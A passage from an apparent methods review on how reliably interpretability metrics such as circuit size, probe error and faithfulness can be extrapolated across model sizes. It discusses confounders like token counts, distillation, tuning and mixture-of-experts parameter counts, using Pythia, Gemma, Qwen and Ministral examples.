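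To test whether better optimisation would remove the problem, Mlodozeniec and Frei generated ten synthetic observations with 2% noise, covering four orders of magnitude of compute. They fitted a three-constant curve, a single power law plus a floor. At 300 times the largest training compute, the estimated compute needed for a given loss differs by a factor of 74.6 between two fits whose misfits differ by less than 0.12%. Because they designed the data to be ambiguous, the example shows that a gap this large can occur, but not how often it does.

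For this case they could also compute a certified envelope, a band guaranteed to contain the forecast of every curve whose misfit is within 1% of the best. The method rewrites the curve so that raising any constant raises the prediction at every measured run. It then considers a box of possible constants, with a lower and an upper limit for each. The predictions from all the lower limits and from all the upper limits bracket every curve in the box. If a measured loss lies outside its bracket, every curve in the box misses it by at least the distance to the bracket. Adding up these distances gives a lower bound on the misfit of any curve in the box, and the algorithm discards the box if the bound is worse than a fit it already has. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and repeats. To find the top of the envelope at a target scale, it always works on the box with the highest possible forecast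 and stops when that box contains only near-optimal curves. To find the bottom, it does the same with the box that has the lowest possible forecast.

At 300 times the training range, the envelope for the synthetic data runs from 0.120 to 0.239, but the true loss is 0.045. The data came from two power laws joined inside the measured range, with an exponent of 0.47 before the join, 0.33 after it, and no floor. The fitted curves match the gentler slope after the join with an approach to a floor, so they flatten too early. The best of them misses the ten observations by about 6% on average, three times the noise. A researcher who knew the noise level could have seen that something was wrong, but with one run per size the noise level is unknown.

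A certified envelope therefore covers a different uncertainty from a prediction interval. It includes all the near-best curves of one family but ignores noise. Mlodozeniec and Frei point out that each observation is a single training run and that another seed could change the fit. The 1% tolerance is also far stricter than a short series justifies, since the levelling-off curve in the invented example has a misfit 29% above the line's and still can't be ruled out from the data. The method also needs a lot of computation. Each end of the three-constant envelope took less than a minute, but certifying envelopes for the five-constant curves at the necessary tolerance exceeded the researchers' computing budget, so the figures of 14 and 146 come from local search.

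### Floors and the tuning of small models

Researchers who train their own models can repeat a whole size series and see how much the floor changes. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted the loss formula above to models of 4M to 34M parameters, used 67M and 134M models to guide decisions, and tested the result on a 268M model, eight times the size of the largest model in the fit. The extrapolation worked at that distance, with the best version of the formula predicting the test losses with a root mean squared error of about 0.0045 bits per character.

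They then made several independent estimates of the law, each from 128 runs at 4M, 8M, 17M and 34M parameters. The estimated curves agreed near the data but diverged beyond them, because the estimated floor varied greatly from one sample to the next. At large enough model sizes, the law's forecast is essentially its estimate of the floor, which Lourie and colleagues consider unreliable until the losses begin to level off. Zhao and Ren also note that estimating the floor adds uncertainty that is linked to the uncertainty in the slope.

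Whether two designs share a floor can change which one appears better. Transformers rescale their activations either before or after each processing step, and Lourie and colleagues compared the two designs using models of 4M, 34M and 134M parameters. When each design had its own floor, rescaling afterwards appeared to win eventually, at sizes nobody had trained. When they shared a floor, rescaling beforehand stayed ahead. The researchers settled the question by comparing the designs near the data and considering how hard each was to train well. Someone comparing two kinds of probe across a size series would also have to choose between shared and separate floors, usually with fewer models.

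Whether a scaling law was visible also depended on how thoroughly researchers tuned the hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate and batch size that they fix before training. Lourie and colleagues trained many random combinations at every model size and kept the best. With 4 combinations per size there was no law to fit, and 16 were still too few. With 64 the law appeared but extrapolated badly, and only 256 gave accurate forecasts. Small models are harder to tune. At 4M parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134M.

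Poor tuning therefore biases the trend, because it can only make a model worse and it affects small models more. A series tuned equally carelessly at every size will tend to show a steeper improvement than size alone would produce. Lourie and colleagues also derived how quickly random search approaches the best settings. If two hyperparameters effectively matter, 100 runs get about as close to the optimum as 14 runs would if one mattered, or about 860 if three did. Such searches were practical because a 4M model trains in under an hour on a single processor. Interpretability researchers who download a series of models inherit its developers' tuning. If a probe's accuracy or a circuit's size depends on how well a model was trained, which seems likely though Lourie and colleagues did not test it, that tuning will also affect the trend they measure.

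### Bounded metrics and thresholds

Loss has no upper limit, but many interpretability metrics do, such as AUROC and the share of dictionary entries that readers can name. One way to keep forecasts within these limits is to fit the line to the logit, ln(y/(1 − y)), and convert back. For the invented series, this gives 0.90 at 10T, close to the forecast from the power law in the remaining error. The method also assumes that the ceiling is exactly 1, which the fit does not test.

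The choice of axis also changes which measurements matter most to the forecast. An uncertainty of 0.005 in AUROC is 5% of a probe error of 0.10 but half of a probe error of 0.01, so on a logarithmic axis the same measurement noise is ten times larger for the better probe. The better probe normally belongs to the largest model, which has the most weight in the forecast. The smallest models may be too small for the probe to find anything. Zhao and Ren describe the power law for loss as a finite middle stretch between a plateau, where a model does no better than a best guess, and the floor. Including a few models from the plateau makes the fitted slope too shallow.

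Some metrics also apply a cut-off. If a study counts a circuit as found when its faithfulness reaches 0.80, only the two largest models in the invented series pass, and the underlying rise of 0.12 looks like a sudden jump between 10B and 32B. With a cut-off of 0.90, none of the five models pass, and a trend fitted to those results would never predict a pass. Even when curves are fitted to the faithfulness values themselves, a modest disagreement between them can become a very large one about when the metric will reach the cut-off. The straight line reaches 0.90 at 1.6T and the power law in the remaining error reaches it at 14T, while the levelling-off curve never does.

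The dispute about emergent abilities concerned this effect. In 2022 Wei and colleagues listed 137 abilities that appear in large language models but not in smaller ones, with near-random performance up to some critical size and a steep rise after it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps came from the metrics. According to their abstract, quoted in *Emergence* (2025), nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce apparent jumps where linear or continuous ones change smoothly. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) contrasts accuracy with token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to change to correct an answer.

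Suppose a model must produce a ten-token answer and gets each token right independently with the same probability. As that probability rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9 across a series of model sizes, the expected number of wrong tokens falls from five to one. The chance of a completely correct answer is the probability raised to the tenth power, so it rises from 0.1% to 35%. Most of that rise comes at the end, since the chance is still below 3% when the per-token probability is 0.7.

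Later papers accept that the choice of metric can create apparent jumps, but not that it explains every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tests the explanation directly on checkpoints of models in training, using two sets of multiple-choice questions (MMLU and C-Eval). Besides accuracy, it reports two continuous metrics, the probability the model gave to the correct choice and the Brier score (the squared difference between predicted probabilities and the truth). All three metrics improved abruptly once the pretraining loss fell below a certain value. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists modular arithmetic, the periodic table and two translation tasks as cases where changing the metric does not remove the jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes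 that metric choice accounts for some reported cases, but that sharp transitions also occur in per-example losses and in internal representations during single training runs.

The survey also criticizes the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get an emergence score of 8.5, which is the total rise of 85 points divided by the median step of 10. That is below the cut-off for calling the ability emergent, which is odd because the last step is 70 points. But with only three steps, no statistic could distinguish a jump from the steep part of a smooth S-shaped curve.

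A cut-off can still matter in practice, as with a limit on a safety monitor's false alarms. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute is about more than a metric's mathematical form, because the metric also has to reflect whether the model has mastered the task. When a cut-off matters, it is better to fit the continuous measurement and apply the cut-off to the forecast than to fit yes-or-no results.

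### Changes above the largest measured model

A real change of regime is a harder problem than a cut-off that a researcher imposed. Suppose that above 300B parameters the models in the invented series begin to do the task by a second route, which the circuit search misses, and that faithfulness drops to 0.60. The five measurements would be the same, and so would the fitted line, the R² of 0.95 and the interval of 0.82 to 0.96 at 1T.

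Two curves that agree at every measured size but differ at larger ones fit the data equally well, so more runs at the measured sizes or less noise would not help choose between them. Any reason to prefer the curve that continues smoothly has to come from elsewhere, such as a theory of the mechanism or measurements of larger models in another family. If Hanna and Ameisen had stopped at the smaller Qwen3 models, their trend would not have shown the planning that appears only in the larger ones.

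One might hope that some continuous quantity builds up before the change and gives it away. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the general case as a hidden score that grows smoothly with scale s,

z = a·log s + b,

and an ability that switches on when z exceeds a threshold τ. If researchers can measure z, models below the switch are enough to estimate a and b. They reveal nothing about τ. When the threshold is a cut-off that the researcher chose, τ is known and the crossing can be forecast, with all the uncertainty about the curve. When it belongs to the way the model works, somebody has to observe a crossing before anyone can say where it is.

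Training checkpoints are one place to look for threshold crossings, because a single model may cross a threshold as it learns. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, which its researchers interpret as a real reorganisation of the model. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions that transitions in behaviour and in internal mechanisms can follow different patterns. The threshold a small model crosses during training may also differ from the one a larger model crosses because of its size.

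## What else changes when model size changes

A developer who trains a larger model usually changes more than the number of parameters. The larger model tends to be trained on more text, and the developer may train the smaller models in the family to imitate the largest one. If a line is fitted to size alone, the estimated effect of size includes the effects of all these changes. Even if the relationship is linear with very little scatter, the line can therefore give a wrong forecast for a model whose developer made different choices.

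### The omitted-variable formula

Suppose a metric y depends on both the model size N and the number of training tokens T:

y = a + b·log N + c·log T + error,

with logarithms to base 10. The coefficient b is the change in the metric when size grows tenfold and the token count stays the same, and c is the change when the token count grows tenfold at a fixed size. Suppose also that the developer gives larger models more tokens, so that a least-squares line of log T against log N has slope e.

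A researcher who plots the metric against size alone gets the slope Sxy/Sxx. Substituting the formula for y splits Sxy into b·Sxx and c·Sxt, where Sxt sums the products of the deviations of log N and log T from their averages. Since Sxt/Sxx is e, the fitted slope is

b + c·e

plus noise. The extra term c·e is the omitted-variable bias. It vanishes if tokens do not affect the metric, or if the token count does not vary with size. Measuring more models with the same recipe reduces the noise but not the bias, so the prediction interval closes in on a slope that is not b.

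A biased slope can still give a good forecast. If the target's developer followed the same rule for tokens, the target got the extra tokens too, and the bias belongs in the forecast. Otherwise the forecast is too high by

c·(log T_trend − log T_target),

where T_trend is the token count that the family's recipe implies for a model of the target's size. A forecaster therefore needs to know something about the target's training as well as its size.

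Researchers often think in tokens per parameter, T/N, but no series of models can hold both T and T/N fixed while size varies, so a pure size effect is hard to define. If a developer trains every size on the same number of tokens, e = 0 and the fitted slope is b, but tokens per parameter fall tenfold with each tenfold increase in size. If the developer holds tokens per parameter fixed instead, e = 1 and the slope is b + c.

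### What developers changed along each series

The table shows how much recipes differ. The Pythia figures come from Biderman and colleagues, who trained all eight sizes on the same 299.9 billion tokens. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) covers Qwen2, Alibaba's predecessor to Qwen2.5. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes how Google trained the smaller Gemma 2 models, and *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) gives the Gemma 2 token counts. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes three models from the French company Mistral. The e values are calculated from the nominal sizes.

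| Series | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter, smallest to largest | e | Other differences between sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M–12B | 0.3T at every size | 4,300 to 25 | 0 | Learning rate, width of attention heads, arithmetic at 1.0B |
| Qwen2 dense, 0.5B–72B | 12T for 0.5B, about 7T for the rest | 24,000 to 97 | −0.08 | Looser text filtering for 0.5B |
| Gemma 2, 2B–27B | 2T, 8T, 13T | 1,000 to 480 | 0.73 | 2B and 9B learned from the 27B model |
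| Gemma 3, 1B–27B | 2T, 4T, 12T, 14T | 2,000 to 520 | 0.64 | No images and a shorter context for 1B |
| Ministral 3, 3B–14B | 1T–3T, after an inherited start | Not comparable | Undefined | Each size is a cut-down version of a larger one |

If a metric obeyed the same law in every family, with b = 0.03 and c = 0.05, its fitted size slope would be 0.030 in Pythia, 0.026 in Qwen2, 0.062 in Gemma 3 and 0.067 in Gemma 2. Four research groups, each studying one family, could report their slopes correctly and still disagree by up to a factor of 2.6 about the effect of size.

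The Qwen2 entry is unusual because the Qwen team trained the 0.5B model on 12 trillion tokens and the larger models on 7 trillion. The team had first assembled 7 trillion tokens, then relaxed its quality threshold to reach 12 trillion. The larger set brought no significant improvement, so the team used the smaller one for the larger models to reduce cost. Token count and text quality therefore both change between the 0.5B model and the larger ones, and a regression cannot separate their effects.

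The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* describes a pretraining dataset of 18 trillion tokens. If every model size was trained on all of it, the 0.5B model got 36,000 tokens per parameter and the 72B model got 250. *Ministral 3* gives token counts of 36 trillion for Qwen3 and 15 trillion for Llama 3. On the same assumption, the Qwen3 ratio would fall from 60,000 tokens per parameter at 0.6B to 1,125 at 32B.

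### Gemma 3 in the formula

Gemma 3 is a good test case because the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* states a token budget for each size. The logarithms of the four budgets and the four sizes have a correlation of 0.98. Suppose a researcher measures faithfulness in these models and finds the slope from the invented series, 0.062 per factor of ten in size. Size alone could produce that slope (b = 0.062, c = 0), as could tokens alone (b = 0, c = 0.098) or many combinations of the two, such as b = 0.030 and c = 0.05. The size-only and tokens-only predictions differ by at most 0.010 at any of the four sizes, which is less than the scatter of 0.013 in the invented series.

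The three explanations give different predictions for the target model. Extending Gemma 3's token trend to one trillion parameters gives about 156 trillion training tokens, which a size-only forecast implicitly assumes. If the target's developer used 36 trillion tokens, as Alibaba did for Qwen3, the forecast is right if only size matters, 0.03 too high under the mixture, and 0.06 too high if only tokens matter. The 0.06 error is almost as large as the invented forecast's half-width of 0.069 at that size, which allows only for noise.

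The obvious remedy is to put both variables into the regression, and with four models it fails. When two explanatory variables have correlation r, the standard error of the size coefficient becomes

s / √(Sxx·(1 − r²)).

Statisticians call this problem collinearity. For Gemma 3, 1 − r² is 0.038, so the variance of the coefficient is 26 times what it would be if tokens and size were uncorrelated. Fitting a third constant to four points also leaves one degree of freedom instead of two, which raises the critical value of t from 4.3 to 12.7. Together, these effects widen the 95% interval for the slope b from ±4.0s to ±60s. With s = 0.013, the wider interval is ±0.78 per factor of ten, while the slope itself is probably below 0.1.

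The regression fails because token count varies little once its trend with model size is removed. The 12B model was trained on 28% more tokens than its size predicts, the 4B model on 15% fewer, the 27B model on 11% fewer and the 1B model on 3% more. The regression can estimate the effect of tokens only from these small departures, and noise in the metric easily hides that effect. The solution is to train models whose token counts don't follow their size.

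Image input and context length also change with model size. The 1B model has no vision encoder and handles 32,000 tokens of context, while the larger three process images and handle 128,000. A metric that shifts with image training would show a step between 1B and 4B, which a researcher with four data points might mistake for the steep start of a curve.

### Pythia is cleaner, but not clean

All Pythia models were trained on the same number of tokens, so e is zero and the token count cannot bias the size slopes. Biderman and colleagues put consistency ahead of performance in two other choices. They used a batch size of about 2.1 million tokens for every model, although many researchers expected this to cause problems for small models. They also used the same layout of attention and MLP layers throughout, although others had advised against it below 6B parameters. Neither choice seemed to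 hurt the models.

The peak learning rate falls in steps from 0.001 at 70M to 0.00012 at 6.9B and 12B, a factor of eight. Its logarithm has a correlation of −0.97 with log size and a slope of −0.42. The omitted-variable formula applies here as it does to tokens, so if a tenfold higher learning rate raised a metric by 0.05, the fitted size slope would be 0.02 too low. Using one learning rate for every model size would probably not have solved the problem, because the best rate depends on size and a poorly tuned small model also biases a trend.

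The architecture varies irregularly across model sizes, which matters for circuits. These figures cover the six sizes in the circuit search by Tigges and colleagues, who count attention heads and MLPs as nodes.

| Size | Layers | Heads per layer | Activation width | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 512 | 54 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 768 | 156 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 408 |
| 1.0B | 16 | 8 | 2,048 | 144 |
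| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 408 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 2,560 | 1,056 |

The 1.0B model has fewer nodes than the 160M model because it has few layers and a small number of very wide heads. The 410M and 1.4B models have the same number of nodes. Because the 1.0B model has so few, a circuit measured in nodes could easily shrink between 410M and 1.0B, whatever the extra parameters do. Width also changes unevenly with model size, which could affect probes. For example, a probe on the 1.0B model has as many inputs as a probe on the 1.4B model.

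The 1.0B model also differs from the others in its number format. The Pythia project's notes, as carried by the software index Ecosyste.ms, list half precision (fp16) for every other size. The 1.0B model's loss spiked late in training and did not recover, so the developers switched it to bf16, which also uses 16 bits but covers a much wider range of values with fewer significant digits. The paper's configuration table lists only fp16. It is unknown whether the format affects circuits or features, and any effect would be hard to separate from that of the model's unusual heads.

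In the first public version of the suite, the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models had twice the batch size of the others, and the learning rate fell to zero at the end of training for the two largest models but to 10% of its peak for the rest. Biderman and colleagues removed these two irregularities by retraining the whole suite, and replaced the old models on 31 March 2023. They reran their analyses, and the findings held. But a study that used models downloaded before that date still has these confounders, even though its model names may be the same as those in later studies.

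### Smaller models made from larger ones

Distillation trains a small model (the student) on the predictions of a larger one (the teacher). In ordinary pretraining the target is the single token that came next in the text. *Gemma 2* describes minimising

−Σ P_T(x)·log P_S(x)

over all possible next tokens x, where P_T and P_S are the probabilities from the teacher and the student. After "John gave a drink to", the student learns that *Mary* is likely and also how likely the teacher finds *them* or *his*. The Gemma 3 team uses a cheaper version with 256 sampled tokens per position. Either way, a token of distilled text carries more information than a token of plain text, so token counts with and without distillation are not on the same scale.

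In Gemma 2, only the 2B and 9B models were distilled, with the 27B model as their teacher, according to *A Dialectic Pipeline*. If distillation shifts a metric by δ, the fitted slope changes by −0.83δ per tenfold increase in size, and the forecast for an undistilled model of one trillion parameters is off by −1.08δ. The forecast error is slightly larger than the effect of distillation because the line extrapolates the difference between students and teacher to larger, undistilled models. A researcher with only these three models could not detect either error from the fit.

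To make the Ministral 3 models, Mistral first pruned Mistral Small 3.1 from 24B parameters to 14B. It removed the layers that amplify their input least, rotated the activation space and kept the directions with the most variance, and deleted the least active MLP units. It then trained the 14B model to reproduce the 24B model's predictions, pruned the result to 8B, trained it to match the 24B model again, and repeated the procedure to reach 3B.

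The 3B, 8B and 14B models all descend from the pretraining run of one 24B model, so their errors around a size trend are not independent. If the 24B model handles a task through an unusual circuit, its descendants may inherit the circuit, and the shared quirk would not appear in the residuals. The scatter s would then understate how far an unrelated model would deviate. The token count also no longer measures total training, since the 1 to 3 trillion tokens come on top of whatever the 24B model saw. Because the 24B model is the only teacher, the ratio of teacher size to student size is 8 for the 3B model, 3 for the 8B model and 1.7 for the 14B model. That ratio has a correlation of exactly −1 with student size on logarithmic axes, so no regression could separate their effects.

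The ratio of teacher size to student size seems to matter, at least for performance. *Ministral 3* confirms earlier reports of a capacity gap, in which a stronger teacher does not produce a stronger student during pretraining. For one student, the Gemma 3 team found a small teacher better for short training and a large teacher better for long training. The teacher's effect therefore depends on the token budget, which in Gemma 3 varies with model size.

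Benchmark scores show how shared ancestry can affect a forecast. We can fit a line to the scores of the three Ministral 3 base models, extend it to 24B, only 1.7 times the size of the largest, and compare the forecast with the parent model's score.

| Benchmark | 3B | 8B | 14B | Line extended to 24B | 24B parent, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 59.2 | 68.1 | 74.9 | 79.9 | 79.3 |
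| MATH (competition problems) | 60.1 | 62.6 | 67.6 | 69.1 | 55.8 |

The line is almost exactly right for TriviaQA but 13 points too high for MATH, where even the 3B model beats the parent model Mistral made it from. Something in the later training, perhaps the choice of text, raised the maths scores of all three smaller models. Both trends look equally plausible within the series, so a researcher would need to know how the models were trained to tell which one to trust.

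Benchmark scores give only rough bounds on how much distillation can matter, and direct measurements of its effect on circuits, probes or features would be more useful. In *T5Gemma 2* (2025), adding distillation to one training recipe raised average scores by only about 0.4 points at the 1B size. That probably understates the general effect, because these models started from the weights of Gemma 3, which had already been trained partly by distillation. At the other extreme, *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) examines a public model from which Nvidia had removed half the layers before retraining it by distillation on about 94 billion tokens. The resulting model kept 49% of the original's accuracy on school maths problems and 34% on a coding test. The paper warns that this comparison mixes the effects of pruning, distillation and different data.

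Distillation could also change internal measurements more directly. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), which describes the method behind that public model, recommends matching only the teacher's output probabilities when the pruned model keeps most of its layers. When many layers are removed, it recommends also matching the teacher's intermediate activations and embeddings. A model trained this way learns to copy the quantities that a probe reads. If the smallest models in a series lose the most layers, the copying would be strongest in those models and could flatten a probe trend. The same paper reports that its 8B model needed 40 times fewer training tokens than an earlier 8B model from Nvidia, so a token count may reveal little about such a model.

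Developers also adjust the later stages of training by size. *Ministral 3* reports that ordinary fine-tuning on worked reasoning made the 3B model verbose and repetitive, so for that size only, the team used distillation from a larger reasoning model at that stage. The smallest model in a probe trend across the reasoning versions would therefore have been trained differently from the others. Comparing base models avoids this problem, but they are less like the models people deploy.

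### How token count changes a model of fixed size

Pythia's checkpoints allow a partial estimate of c because they are copies of the same model saved after different numbers of training tokens. Biderman and colleagues report benchmark scores after 195 billion and 300 billion tokens. On LAMBADA, in which a model must supply the last word of a passage, the extra tokens raised accuracy from 0.684 to 0.705 at 12B. They lowered it from 0.214 to 0.185 at 70M and from 0.368 to 0.328 at 160M. The standard errors are about 0.006. So c is positive for the larger models and negative for the two smallest, which the formula can't capture with a single c.

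Adding an interaction term d·log N·log T allows for this. The size slope at a given token count becomes b + d·log T, so it depends on when in training the researcher measures. For example, Biderman and colleagues tracked how much more accurately models multiply numbers that are common in the training text than numbers that are rare. With four worked examples in the prompt, the accuracy gap at four model sizes was as follows.

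| Tokens seen | 160M | 1.0B | 2.8B | 12B | Slope per factor of ten in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 | 6 points |
| 300 billion | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 | 40 points |

At 27 billion tokens, the four runs show a gentle trend with model size. In the finished models, the slope is almost seven times steeper, and the rise between 1.0B and 2.8B looks like a jump. Both results come from the same runs, with every model trained on the same number of tokens at each comparison. A trend measured at one token count therefore need not hold at another, even if no confounder varies with size.

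This gap concerns behaviour, but Tigges and colleagues also tracked changes inside models during training. At a fixed size, attention heads in a circuit sometimes weakened in their role or stopped performing it, while the model did the task equally well. The size of the circuit could also fluctuate considerably while its algorithm stayed the same. Part of the scatter in a trend of circuit size may therefore come from the checkpoint at which each run ended. In a family whose larger models train on more tokens, the circuits being compared are also at different stages of these changes.

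The deduplicated copy of Pythia gives a small test of the data mixture. At every size it has the same architecture and number of training tokens as the standard model, but it was trained on about one and a half passes through 207 billion tokens instead of a single partial pass through the full collection. Its LAMBADA accuracy was 0.003 to 0.018 higher, depending on size. That difference is small next to the effect of size, but deduplication is also a much milder change of data than adding images or switching to synthetic text.

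Estimates from checkpoints are also imperfect, because a checkpoint at 195 billion tokens differs from the model a developer would get from a 195-billion-token run. The learning rate in Pythia falls steadily to a tenth of its peak, and the checkpoint missed the final stage of that decline. Correcting a published size trend would also require a value of c for the circuit, probe or dictionary of features being measured, and none of these experiments provides one.

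### Pooling families

Each family has only a few sizes, so plotting several families together gives more points and a wider range. The families' different token budgets could also, in principle, weaken the collinearity. However, each family has its own training recipe.

Pooling model families can reverse a trend, as in this invented example. Family A has faithfulness of 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84 at 1B, 3.2B and 10B parameters. Family B has 0.70, 0.72 and 0.74 at 10B, 32B and 100B. Within each family, faithfulness rises by 0.04 for each tenfold increase in model size. A single line fitted to all six points falls by 0.044 per tenfold increase, because the family with the larger models has lower scores. This is Simpson's paradox. For a one-trillion-parameter model, the pooled line predicts 0.68, while extending family B alone gives 0.78 and family A alone gives 0.92.

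Pooling model families loosened the fits in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which fitted power laws to the loss of 32 models spanning five orders of magnitude in size. On Wikipedia text, R² was 0.97 within the Qwen models, 0.96 within OpenAI's GPT-2 series and 0.94 within Pythia, but 0.84 for all models together. The paper also split the loss into three components, one of which reflects how much probability a model gives to correct tokens overall. The R² for that component was 0.81 in Pythia, 0.65 in GPT-2 and 0.30 in Qwen. Across all families it was 0.02, so the apparently solid trend in Pythia did not appear in the pooled data. R² alone is not enough to tell whether the families' lines differ in height, slope or both.

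Newer training recipes also make size a poor guide to capability. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* reproduces a March 2025 leaderboard that rates the 27B Gemma 3 model at 1338 and the 405B Llama 3.1 model, which is 15 times larger, at 1269. The 27B Gemma 2 model, released less than a year before Gemma 3, is rated 1220. If a metric follows capability more closely than it follows parameter count, pooling models from different years makes release date another confounder.

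A better pooled analysis gives each family its own intercept and estimates one shared slope. In the invented case, this recovers the slope of 0.04 exactly. However, it assumes that the slope is the same in every family, and probe error, for one, falls faster in some families than in others. The method also provides no intercept for a target in a new family. The two invented families are 0.14 apart at 10B. If a third family's value at 10B comes from the same distribution, two examples give a 95% interval of ±1.5 for it, on a scale from 0 to 1. More families would shrink that interval quickly if they resemble the target's family in relevant ways.

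### The target's position on the size axis

Even with a clean slope, extrapolating to a target model requires a value of N, and a mixture-of-experts model has two candidates: total parameters and active parameters. The table applies the invented probe's power law to both. The counts for Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash come from *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (2026), and the others come from the Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 technical reports.

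| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Probe error by total | Probe error by active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 26B | 3.8B | 0.075 | 0.134 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 35B | 3B | 0.069 | 0.144 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284B | 13B | 0.037 | 0.092 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 397B | 17B | 0.033 | 0.085 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671B | 37B | 0.028 | 0.067 |

For the three largest models, the choice of count changes the forecast by a factor of about 2.5, more than the factor of 2.1 from noise in the invented one-trillion forecast.

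Whether total or active parameters are the better measure of size may depend on the metric. A circuit for one prompt can only use the parameters that were active on that prompt, which suggests the active count. A feature dictionary trained on varied text learns from activations that many different experts helped produce, so the total might matter more. A probe reads one activation vector, whose length need not follow either count. These are guesses, and the available models do little to test them. The Qwen3.5 generation includes a dense 27B model as well as the two in the table. From smallest to largest, the order is 27B, 35B, 397B by total parameters and 35B, 397B, 27B by active parameters, and the correlation between the two counts on logarithmic axes is only 0.23. A strong size trend would therefore look different on the two axes, but three models that also differ in architecture could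 not settle which count is right.

Dense models can raise the same question on a smaller scale. The two smallest Gemma 4 models store a separate table of embeddings for each layer, which is why their effective sizes (2.3B and 4.5B) are well below their totals (5B and 8B). Between these two models, a metric that is linear in the logarithm of effective size has a slope about 40% steeper when plotted against total size. Both models also reuse stored attention data across layers, which the 12B and 31B models do not, so the attention mechanism changes partway up the series.

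For a closed frontier model, a forecaster has to guess the total size, the active fraction and the token count, and may not know whether a larger teacher model was used in training. If the model has one trillion parameters with 5% active, the forecaster could plot its size as either 1T or 50B. In the invented series, this choice changes the faithfulness forecast from 0.89 to 0.81, before adjusting for token count.

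## Trends in circuits across model sizes

Some papers report a number that changes with model size, such as how many components a circuit needs. Some report that models of different sizes do a task in the same way, and often one paper reports both. Researchers can fit a line only to the numbers, but the evidence for those is weaker than the evidence that the models do the task in the same way.

### Circuit size in Pythia

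Tigges and colleagues reported in 2024 that larger Pythia models need larger circuits for the same task. Their search holds faithfulness at about 80% in every model, so the node count varies instead. They used the John and Mary task and three others, in which the model has to prefer *are* to *is* after "The keys on the cabinet", pick an ending above 32 after "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and refer to a man named Paul as *he*.

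"LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale" averages each model's node count over all of its training checkpoints and correlates the averages with model size. The paper does not state how many models each correlation includes, but its circuit search covered six sizes, from 70M to 2.8B. For six models with normal errors and no trend, the chance of a correlation at least as strong as r in either direction is 1 − (3r − r³)/2. The table gives this p-value and the 95% interval from Fisher's transformation.

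| Task | r | p-value, six models | 95% interval for r |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 0.72 | 0.11 | −0.22 to 0.97 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.72 | 0.11 | −0.22 to 0.97 |
| Later year | 0.90 | 0.015 | 0.33 to 0.99 |
| Gendered pronoun | 0.60 | 0.21 | −0.41 to 0.95 |

Only the later-year task passes the usual 0.05 cut-off, and it narrowly misses the 0.0125 that a standard correction for four tests requires. All four correlations are positive, which is some evidence of a trend, but they come from the same six models, so one unusual model can push all four in the same direction.

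The 70M model never learns the task with John and Mary, so Tigges and colleagues leave it out of their analysis of the algorithm. It still appears in their plot of circuit sizes, where it has the fewest nodes. With only five usable models, the same r of 0.72 would have a p-value of 0.17.

The correlations may also arise because larger Pythia models mostly have more attention heads and MLPs to choose from, rather than because the models work differently. Across the six sizes, the total number of nodes has a correlation of 0.90 with the parameter count and 0.75 with its logarithm. If every circuit took the same share of its model's nodes, circuit size would have exactly these correlations with model size, and none of the four reported values is higher than 0.90. The search is also capped at 5% of all connections, so the cap rises with the number of connections. Tigges and colleagues attribute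 the growth to more heads taking on the same role in a larger model. That is compatible with a constant share, and the correlations don't show whether the share rises, falls or stays constant.

A second set of Pythia circuits makes the dependence on architecture easier to see. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then other tokens, then A B C, and must produce D. They found circuits with ACDC, a method that tries removing each connection in turn and drops it if the model's output barely changes. They report the number of connections in each model and the share that ACDC kept, and multiplying the two gives the circuit size.

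| Size | Connections in the model | Share kept | Connections kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 1,324 | 32.9% | 440 |
| 160M | 11,467 | 12.2% | 1,400 |
| 410M | 80,581 | 4.3% | 3,500 |
| 1.0B | 10,009 | 9.4% | 940 |
| 1.4B | 80,581 | 2.6% | 2,100 |

The circuit in the 1.0B model is smaller than the one in the 160M model. On logarithmic axes, the number of connections kept correlates at 0.96 with the number available but only 0.55 with the parameter count. A power law fits the first three sizes almost perfectly, but it predicts about 15,000 connections at 1.4B, seven times the measured number.

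However, these circuits differ in how faithful they are to the full models. Makou and colleagues chose the threshold for removing a connection separately for each model. The KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the circuit's predictions and the full model's is 0.24 for the 70M model and 0.50 for the 1.4B model. Moving to the next threshold up or down changes circuit size by a factor of two to three, which is as large as most of the differences in the table.

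### Planning that appears at 4B to 14B

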